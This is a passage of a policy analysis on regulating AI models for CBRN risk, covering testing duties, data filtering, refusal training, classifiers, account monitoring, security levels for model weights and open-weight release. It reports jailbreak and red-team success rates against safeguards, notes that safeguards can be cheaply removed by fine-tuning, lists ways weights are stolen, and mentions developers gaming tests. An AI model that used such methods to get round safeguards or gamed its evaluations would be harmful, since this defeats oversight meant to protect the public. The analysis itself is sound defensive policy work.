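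Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the government evaluate a biological model before release if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on very large quantities of biological data, or with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. ESM3 would have needed about a hundred times more compute to reach the first threshold, so at the time nearly all the models covered would have been those trained on sensitive data. Officials would use the test results to decide whether to restrict a model, "with a presumption toward openness".

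In testimony to Congress in December 2025, Pannu proposed that Congress authorise CAISI to define the narrow class of biological models that pose risks to society, using a list of "capabilities of concern" instead of a compute figure. CAISI would reassess the list at least every six months. The list resembles the existing federal categories for dual-use research of concern, which cover experiments whose results could be misused.

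The threshold in Biden's order is easier to apply, because a developer can check it with one multiplication. However, it treats a model for designing industrial enzymes the same as one for designing viruses. Pannu's list would match the danger more closely and could change with the science, but experts do not yet agree on which capabilities matter or how to test for them, as Pannu acknowledges. Academic researchers also need to know before they start training whether their model will be regulated. CAISI could help by naming the types of data and the design tasks that make a test necessary.

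Rules could also control the data used to train models. Pannu and colleagues have drafted five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access rules at each level and the strictest for a small amount of new, sensitive data on pathogens. Some developers already remove data on viruses and toxins before training, but no government-backed panel has told them which data to remove. Biden's order required agencies to review their own data for CBRN dangers before releasing it, including the possibility that someone would use it to train AI (Federal Register, 2023). Access rules can affect small models as much as large ones and take effect before a dangerous model exists, but they do little about data that is already public.

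Any rule for biological tools would have to apply regardless of the developer's revenue, because university groups build many of them and none is likely to spend $1 billion on AI. An American law could still cover most of the largest models. Bloomfield and colleagues surveyed 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models with the most training compute.

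### Compute as a first filter

Measured capability is the better criterion in principle, because the rules are meant to reduce uplift, and a long training run only suggests that a model might provide it. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous distilled model or design tool and exempt a very large model with no useful knowledge of weapons. But nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so if the law applied only to models already known to be dangerous, developers could avoid it by not testing their models.

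The law therefore has to rely on a fact about the model that is known before testing, and training compute can serve for general-purpose models. Biden's order defined the models by capability but used compute to decide who had to report until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it does pose them.

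The right compute threshold depends on what the rules require of the models above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train 10 models a year above 10^26 operations and 60 above 10^25. If the rules require only a $500,000 test for each covered model, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 costs an extra $25 million a year. If each model also needs $10 million of audits, security and safeguards, lowering it costs an extra $525 million. It is therefore cheaper to require tests at a low compute threshold and reserve the expensive duties for models that turn out to be dangerous.

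The FRONTIER Act assigns its expensive duties according to a developer's revenue and spending. Large developers must set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but no test result can move a developer into a higher tier. If a small company's model proved able to help with a biological weapon, the Commerce Department could use its emergency power once the risk was imminent, but the company would still not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor.

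## Required testing and safeguards against misuse

The fourth premise is that effective precautions exist and that legislators can write them into law. For safety duties, this means that tests can identify models that could help with a CBRN weapon, and that safeguards can make this help much harder to get. Even if both are true, a badly drafted law could let developers comply without reducing the risk much.

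Many proposals are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further training until it does. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, works through an example about CBRN weapons. People can support such a rule whether or not they expect dangerous models soon, because the developer has to do little more than run the tests until a model has the dangerous capability.

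### The duty step by step

In its draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training begins. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help, and what harm would follow. The draft suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Carnegie's example is someone with a college education, no deep knowledge of the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

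Carnegie calls its capability threshold a tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would measure this chance, but developers can test a model's capabilities. NIST's draft sets no tripwire. It leaves developers to decide how much risk they will tolerate and to match their safeguards to the model's capabilities. In comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) of GovAI argued that estimates of the probability and severity of harm should not determine release decisions, and asked NIST to recommend capability thresholds as well.

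The developer then tests the model with its safeguards removed, because refusals can hide its capabilities. Carnegie ranks the tests by how closely they match the real danger. Asking novices to make an actual weapon would be the closest match but is unacceptable, so the best alternative is a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute, like the one Active Site ran. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future model and answer participants' questions by text message. This shows where expert advice matters most, and the transcripts supply realistic questions for later automated tests. Written questions are the cheapest option, and a poor score is more conclusive than a good one.

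NIST's draft recommends starting with cheap tests and paying for better ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. It also lets a developer compare its model with one that others have studied more thoroughly. If a laboratory trial has shown that model A gives dangerous help, and model B does much worse than A on related written questions, the developer of B may conclude that model B's risk is manageable. The comparison saves a small company the cost of its own trial, but it is valid only if scores on the written questions reflect the abilities that mattered in the laboratory.

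Testers have to work hard to get the model's best performance, for instance by improving their prompts, giving it software tools or training it further. NIST's draft tells them to allow for any extra effort a real attacker could put in. Carnegie also recommends a buffer, so that protections begin when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires such a safety margin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies' own frameworks often leave it out.

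If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and has a red team try to get past them. Under Carnegie's rule, the safeguards pass only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to obtain the dangerous advice. NIST's draft recommends a red team that has the right expertise, is independent of the developer and knows at least as much about the system as an attacker would. A team with less time than a real attacker should get an easier task or extra access to compensate.

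The two texts differ most on what happens when safeguards are inadequate. Under Carnegie's text, a developer may not release the model, or even store it, until the protections are ready. NIST's draft suggests delaying the release, limiting it to fewer users or changing the development plan, and leaves the choice to the developer.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious misuse. In its draft, NIST asks developers to define which events they will report and to share verified cases with other developers in a standard format. A legal duty to report needs a shared definition, which can take years to agree on. Khan (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, where Khan makes this point, is an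 Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework. For CBRN risks, a short list of events might work better than a general phrase such as "critical safety incident". The list could include the discovery of a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, or the closure of an account over suspected weapons work.

### Filtering and refusal training

Skilled and persistent people can defeat any of the safeguards described here, so a safeguard's value depends on how much time, skill and money it takes to defeat.

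Developers have to filter data before training, so a developer that later discovers dangerous material in the data may have to repeat an expensive training run. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering by removing text about dual-use biology from language models' training data. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did poorly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore that knowledge, far more than it takes to undo safeguards added after training.

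Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar test on biological design tools in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes with and without data on viruses. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on how well their rankings matched laboratory results. Between the smallest model and the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On all other proteins the two versions improved almost equally, so the filter did little damage to ordinary research uses.

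The protection was uneven. On the mutation test, most of the loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. The protection was also cheap to reverse, since retraining the largest model on the missing data restored its performance for about $80 of computing at most. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Filtering therefore offers limited protection once outsiders have the weights. It is more useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because ordinary users cannot retrain it.

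Filtering training data may work better for CBRN knowledge than for most other dangers. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that filtering can robustly keep models from learning complex scientific subjects, but it does less to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filters also make mistakes, especially across many languages, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a model may infer some of the missing biology from related material.

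Refusal training happens after the model has acquired its knowledge. People or other models rate its answers, and training rewards it for declining dangerous requests. This adds almost no expense once the model is in use, and it works well against people who make dangerous requests directly. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to about 98% of plainly harmful requests and refused only about 0.1% of harmless ones.

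Refusal training does much worse against people who try to get round it. Anthropic reported when it announced its first set of classifiers in February 2025 that an earlier Claude model without them had blocked only 14% of 10,000 machine-written attacks. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. This shows that the weakness is common to the industry, although the total leaves out failed attacks and so doesn't give a success rate. A law that required only refusal training would stop the least determined attackers, who are also the least likely to succeed with a weapon.

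### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trains its CBRN classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is and is not allowed. With the first version, Claude blocked more than 95% of 10,000 attempts to bypass its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, a figure based on only about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000.

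A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described three successive improvements and compared them with the earlier design. That design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and some harmful exchanges passed both. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the request. This worked better but needed about 50% more computing. They then put a less demanding classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only the tenth that seemed suspicious. Finally, they added probes, which are simple calculations on the main model's internal activity. These need very little extra computing because the main model has already done most of it.

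| Design | Computing cost (single classifier = 100) | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | About 67 | 13 in 695,000 red-team queries |
| Single classifier that reads both | 100 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | About 19 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probes | Less than 2.5 | Lowest rate of the four |

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If the oldest design in the table costs as much to run as the 2025 system did, the newest adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. A company could hardly call that an unreasonable burden. False refusals will fall mostly on people who work in biology and chemistry, though, so the average understates the burden on them.

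The evidence that the classifiers resist attack is good but less conclusive than the evidence on their cost. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about CBRN weapons. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that got only one or two dangerous answers would not count, although one answer might be all a trained scientist needed. The counts are also small. Even if the second design were no better than the first, there would be about a one in four chance of finding so few weaknesses in it. All the researchers worked for Anthropic, which sells the model the classifiers protect.

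An attack that gets past a model's safeguards can also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that had got past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy would most hinder a novice who depends on the model to catch mistakes, but other methods may reduce accuracy less.

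### Identity checks and account monitoring

Identity checks let a developer give a vaccine researcher fuller answers while staying strict with everyone else. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft describes three tiers of access. Help with general scientific reading might require only a basic identity check. Laboratory assistance could also require proof that the user belongs to a research institution, along with closer monitoring. Access to capabilities with almost no legitimate use would be very restricted. Developers can also prepare a separate model for each group. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer can remove from the public version and keep for trusted users.

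Identity checks are hard to evaluate because an impostor who passes looks like any other researcher. The checks should keep out most novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them, but they do much less to stop insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would probably have qualified for the highest level of access.

Account monitoring can catch some people whom identity checks miss. It covers a user's behaviour over weeks or months, so it may reveal a pattern in questions that each seemed harmless. The five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists in 2026 suggest that companies find such patterns. Nobody knows how many similar users went unnoticed, so the cases do not give a detection rate.

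Monitoring also flags far more harmless requests than real threats. Suppose a service receives 1 billion requests a week, 100 of them from would-be attackers, and its system flags all 100 along with 0.05% of the rest. That produces about 500,000 flags, of which one in 5,000 is real. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends automated scanning followed by human review, but even a large team could review only the few most suspicious requests. A law that required human review of every flag would encourage companies to flag fewer requests.

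Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring reduces risk only if it leads to timely action. When a developer closes an account, the user keeps any answers already received, so monitoring is more useful against a project that takes months than against someone who needs a single piece of advice.

Safeguards work best together. If refusal training stopped 80% of attempts and a classifier independently stopped 95%, only 1% would get through both. More would get through if the methods that fool one safeguard often fool the other. The evidence supports the fourth premise fairly well for models that stay on the developer's servers, since the best published safeguards are cheap and take skilled people a long time to beat.

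### The measurement objection

An if-then rule depends on knowing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Khan objects that OpenAI's framework would make companies evaluate severe risks, including CBRN capability, that "lack agreed evaluation methods". Later in the same commentary, however, Khan names only loss of control and self-improving AI as having no accepted measurement, which suggests that CBRN capability is easier to measure. Evaluators can already use written tests, expert red-teaming and trials with novices, but they disagree about where to set the pass mark and what the results mean, as the chemists' conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1 showed.

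Running the best kind of test every time would be impractical. Suppose 6% of novices complete a laboratory task without a model, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubles this rate. By the standard formula, they would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site recruited. The trial would take months, and the developer might release a newer model before it finished.

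Cheaper tests can miss capabilities. Testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have, and small changes in the wording of a question can alter the score. These tests can also overstate the risk. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or a model that does well on written questions may still be of little help with laboratory work.

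These errors do not have equal costs. Let *x* be the probability, given the test results, that the model is dangerous. Let *L* be the expected yearly harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, *e* the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and *c* their yearly cost. Safeguards are worth having when *x* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*, or when

*x* > *c* / (*e* × *L*)

If *L* is $200 million, *e* is 50% and *c* is $10 million, the developer should add safeguards when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. If safeguards cost $1 million, the threshold falls to 1%. To be useful, a test only has to show which models are very unlikely to be dangerous, which is what written questions do best. Classifiers have also become cheaper since 2025, which weakens the measurement objection by reducing the cost of false alarms.

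The objection still mostly holds when the consequence is severe. If crossing the threshold means a ban on release, *c* could be billions of dollars, and a regulator would need much better evidence than a score on a written test. A law could reasonably require safeguards on weak evidence but ban release only on strong evidence.

Published test questions can end up in training data, which inflates scores, and detailed threat scenarios could help an attacker. But if the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge the test's quality, and a developer that fails cannot easily challenge the result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests publishing the general method, the broad categories of attacker and how evaluators chose their experts, while restricting specific scenarios and risk estimates to a smaller group. A law could also let developers appeal to reviewers with security clearance, which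 would be fairer to developers, although the public would still have to trust that the pass mark is right.

### Requiring a process

Supporters of binding rules reply that the law can require a process and let an agency update the standards as they mature. Developers would have to describe the threats, test for them seriously, record the results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Carnegie's paper outlined a similar path, from voluntary commitments to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation in perhaps two years.

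That timetable depended on the practices maturing before dangerous models arrived. In 2024 Carnegie wrote that the best models did not appear close to the tripwire. By 2026 Anthropic was treating its most capable models as able to give significant help with known weapons, while the tests were still unsettled. This makes delay riskier, but it also means the first binding standards will probably be cruder than was hoped in the paper.

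If a law leaves the details to an agency, the companies being regulated could end up writing them. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, because they have much of the expertise. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime, and recommends published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. American agencies must also normally give notice of a new binding rule and consider public comments. This makes it harder for companies to influence the rules unnoticed, but it also slows down updates, and fast updates are meant to be the advantage of leaving the details to an agency.

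A developer could also meet a testing requirement by running weak tests, recording them carefully and concluding that its model is safe. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step in the argument instead of checking that each document exists. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and may create false confidence when the risks are poorly understood. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on who reviews it.

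### Prescribing a measure or a result

A rule can name the safeguard that a developer must use, or it can name the level of safety that the developer must reach. The following clause prescribes a measure:

> The developer shall screen every request with one classifier and every answer with another, and shall block any request or answer that either classifier identifies as seeking or providing assistance with a CBRN weapon.

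Under this clause, a small company would know exactly what to build, and an inspector could check within a day whether it had. But the company could comply with a classifier trained on a few crude examples, or one set to flag almost nothing. The clause could also prevent improvements, because it describes the design that Anthropic published in January 2025. The single classifier that replaced that design a year later would break the rule, although it found more attacks and led to a much cheaper system.

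This clause prescribes a result:

> The developer shall not release the model unless a person with a science degree, $50,000 and six months would have less than a 10% chance of obtaining from it the assistance needed to make a CBRN weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

The developer can choose its methods and has a reason to look for better ones, but it is hard to show that it has met the standard. Suppose an attack on the safeguards succeeds only if it gets full answers to all eight of Anthropic's test questions. Red-teamers found no such attack in about 1,700 hours. If an event has not occurred in *n* hours, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate, with 95% confidence, at 3/*n* per hour, which here is one success in about 570 hours. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so the test alone cannot rule out a chance as high as 83% that an attacker working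 that long would succeed. Bringing the upper limit on that chance below 10% would take more than 28,000 hours of testing without a success.

The real chance is probably much lower, because the calculation assumes that the attacker is as skilled as the red-teamers. But testing the model cannot confirm that real attackers are less skilled. In practice, a regulator would have to replace the clause with something it can check, such as a set number of hours of red-teaming by a qualified team. A developer could then hire a mediocre team, or tune its safeguards to the questions it expected. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could also meet the standard by blocking every question about biology, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the model useful for medicine.

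Defining the result as the absence of any attack would avoid these tricks, but the authority could then act only after people had died, which would bring back the weaknesses of liability.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests a way to combine the two kinds of rule. It states each objective as a target outcome and lists practices that can help achieve it. A developer may use a different practice if it documents why this works at least as well. In a binding version, an agency would publish default safeguards, and a developer could replace one by showing that the alternative did at least as well against the same red team. Anthropic could have switched to its single classifier on that basis without waiting for an amendment. Small companies could use the defaults without having to prove anything new. The agency would need staff who can tell a real improvement from a cheaper substitute,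 and would have to keep the defaults up to date because many developers would never do more than they required.

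## Protecting model weights, and the problem of open release

Classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring all run on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the model weights can run the model elsewhere without them. The thief can also undo refusal training with a little further training. The fourth premise therefore depends on security as well as safety. Developers must be able to protect the weights from theft, and legislators must be able to require them to do so. Even perfect security at one company achieves little if another publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

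### What a thief gains

An attacker who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used most of them. Strong defenses against one method do not make up for weak defenses against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee with a grudge.

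By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked, and perhaps a second. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders they trusted, so neither leak required a break-in.

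### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login; logs of who used what |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside reviews |
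| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Very few people with access; software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Most employees who use a model don't need to copy it, so at SL3 they work through software that runs the model without letting them read out its weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have deeper access. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

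Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, and the company answers 1 billion requests a week with 2 kilobytes of text each. The answers also total 2 terabytes, so a company-wide limit loose enough to serve customers would let a thief remove the whole model in about a week. If the company divided the work among 1,000 separate groups of machines and limited each group, a thief inside one of them would need about 19 years. The experts disagreed about whether such limits work without harming legitimate use, and this example suggests that much depends on where the company applies them.

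Hardware protection, also called confidential computing, keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip that uses them, so someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. In 2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for everyday use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, found that commercial AI chips still fell short, partly because their makers do not try to defend them against physical attack.

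The draft also proposes five tiers of staff vetting, with background checks for everyone and interviews with referees for those in the most sensitive jobs. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents without government help. Finally, companies should pay skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights, including by posing as employees.

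SL3 is probably the most important level for CBRN risks, because it covers terrorists, as well as criminals and employees who might sell a stolen model or post it online. A state capable of the most advanced hacking usually has its own weapons scientists and would gain less from a model's advice, though it might still pass stolen weights on or lose them to someone else. The draft's primary use case for SL5, however, is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be valuable to any rival state.

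### What developers claim to meet

Developers rarely disclose their security level on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the SL5 draft's lead author said this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a July 2025 policy paper, stated that no company met SL3.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced stricter security along with Claude Opus 4, designed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most insiders, but not states or the most sophisticated insiders. This is close to the definition of SL3, but nobody can tell whether Anthropic or the policy paper was right without an outside test of the measures.

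An essay by the creators of the RAND levels for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also criticises OpenAI for promising no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay is undated, so both plans may have changed.

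Nobody claims to have reached SL5. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the 2026 draft, which aims to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029.

### A duty to describe or a duty to reach a level

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights. Illinois appears to go further. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that the state's law, signed in July 2026 and effective January 1, 2027, requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and its code of practice asks developers to specify which attackers their security should stop.

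A company can easily meet a duty to describe its defences publicly, and it may face legal trouble if the description is false. But a detailed description would help thieves, so the published version has to be vague, and readers learn little from it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and calls disclosure standards "nowhere near enough". Confidential inspection avoids the problem, because an inspector can see the details without publishing them.

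A required security level helps mainly by binding the least careful company. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each have a model that could help with a biological weapon, and each has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights that year is 23%. If four companies cut their own chance to 1% and the fifth does nothing, the combined chance is still 9%, with most of the risk coming from the fifth. If all five reach 1%, it falls to 5%.

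A legislator cannot simply copy RAND's levels into a statute, because RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed on the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that nothing could seriously hinder a determined superpower. This supports a legal requirement near SL3 but not yet one at SL5. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for any security rules to follow established best practices, which would favour the lower levels.

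*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examines seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. For AI, it compares a government-enforced standard with three alternatives. Making security a condition of federal contracts would reach only companies that want those contracts. An industry certificate would probably have weaker requirements, to avoid discouraging companies from joining, and pure self-regulation would leave security uneven. The government standard would cover every high-risk developer and could include official attempts to break in, with fines or suspension for companies that fail. Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden.

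### The price of the higher levels

Protecting weights becomes much more burdensome at the highest security level, SL5. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years to work and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. To guard against this, it would keep the weights on isolated networks inside shielded buildings. Large amounts of data would have to move between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The IFP essay estimates that purpose-built government facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

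More money cannot remove all the delay, because chip makers need years to add new security features. Even developing the option to protect some models from states could take years, according to *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a small pilot to find out what advanced security would cost for a model in use.

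A law requiring SL5 now would in effect ban the models it covered, because no developer could comply. A more workable law would require something close to SL3 once a model crosses a CBRN threshold, and make the largest developers start early on the slow parts of SL4, such as hardware. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. This makes sense at the higher levels, where companies need intelligence and staff vetting that only governments can provide. The case is weaker for SL3, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford by itself.

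Securing the weights also leaves other ways to copy a developer's work. Competitors can train their own models on the answers its models give. Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to do this in October 2026 (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Classifiers should keep most dangerous biology out of those answers, so this route is less useful for copying CBRN knowledge than for copying general ability. Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a company can lock away weight files, but a short conversation can be enough to reveal a better training method.

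### When the developer publishes the weights

Guarding model weights is pointless if anyone can download them. The EU's code of practice therefore exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already public.

Publication is also permanent, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. A company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model or close a suspicious user's account.

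Safeguards added after the main training run do not last long once a model's weights are public. Developers are trying to make them harder to remove, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that undid such techniques by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. A novice does not need to know how to do this, because someone more skilled can post an altered copy publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

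The largest open models are expensive to run, so Tse and colleagues think they are most dangerous in the hands of well-resourced attackers. Many users will have to rent computers from a data centre, which could refuse to host an altered model. But smaller models keep improving, so this obstacle is likely to shrink.

Open weights also have benefits, most of them unrelated to weapons. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and others can use them to check a developer's claims. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Small companies can build products without depending on a few large suppliers, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model to it. Tse and colleagues also value spreading influence over AI beyond a handful of rich countries and laboratories. A ban on publishing a model's weights would remove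 these benefits along with the dangerous knowledge, unless the developer could separate the two.

### NTIA's advice and what followed

In July 2024 NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor the risks while preparing to act, or accept and promote openness. It found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring, with the option of restricting some future models. It acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence for restrictions might arise only after models with the dangerous capabilities had been released. This is a serious problem because nobody can reverse the release of open weights.

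The evidence of uplift has grown since then, but American policy on open weights has changed less. The White House's unpublished testing framework covers only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relies on anonymous accounts in American media. Open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump, but if the jump comes with a new release, a later review cannot undo that release.

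### Four ways to treat open release

One option is to have no special rule for open-weight developers and give them the same duties as everyone else. The EU does roughly this for the most powerful models, which don't get the exemptions it gives other open models. How strict equal treatment is in practice depends on what the law requires. If it requires safeguards that withstand a determined attacker, a developer cannot comply with safeguards that anyone can remove. But if it requires only disclosure, the developer can publish a worrying test result and the weights on the same day.

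Testing before release has to measure the most dangerous version that others could make from the model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and let it browse the web. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold for biology. OpenAI ran and judged this test itself, but a law could require an outside body to repeat it.

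Comparing a model with those already public is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but it can let the risk increase gradually. Suppose a rule allows each release to be 5% more capable than the best open model before it. After ten releases, the best open model could be 63% more capable without any developer breaking the rule. The law therefore also needs a fixed limit. Tse and colleagues recommend setting it lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer's servers no longer protect a model once it is released openly.

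*Staged access.* Z.AI initially withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model in a controlled setting, more users then got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI released the weights after the safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Z.AI helped write. Staging gives testers time to find problems, but it reduces the risk only if the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights. Early users should also access the model on the developer's servers, since LLaMA leaked after Meta sent the weights to approved researchers.

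*A ban above a capability threshold.* Under its voluntary framework, Z.AI would suspend the release of any model that crosses its red lines, which include biological and chemical dangers. At least one open-weight developer therefore accepts the principle of withholding models above a threshold. In the United States, a legal ban would raise a constitutional question. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

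Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to delay release in doubtful cases. Suppose an open model would bring benefits of $200 million a year but has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case its expected harm is $10 billion. Waiting six months for a better test would forgo $100 million of benefits. If the test catches a dangerous model four times out of five, waiting avoids an expected $400 million of harm. The developer of a closed model could release it now and withdraw it if it failed the test.

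A workable rule would combine these options. Most open models would need no special treatment. The most capable would need a worst-case test, and the developer could not publish the weights of a model that failed.

### Models from abroad

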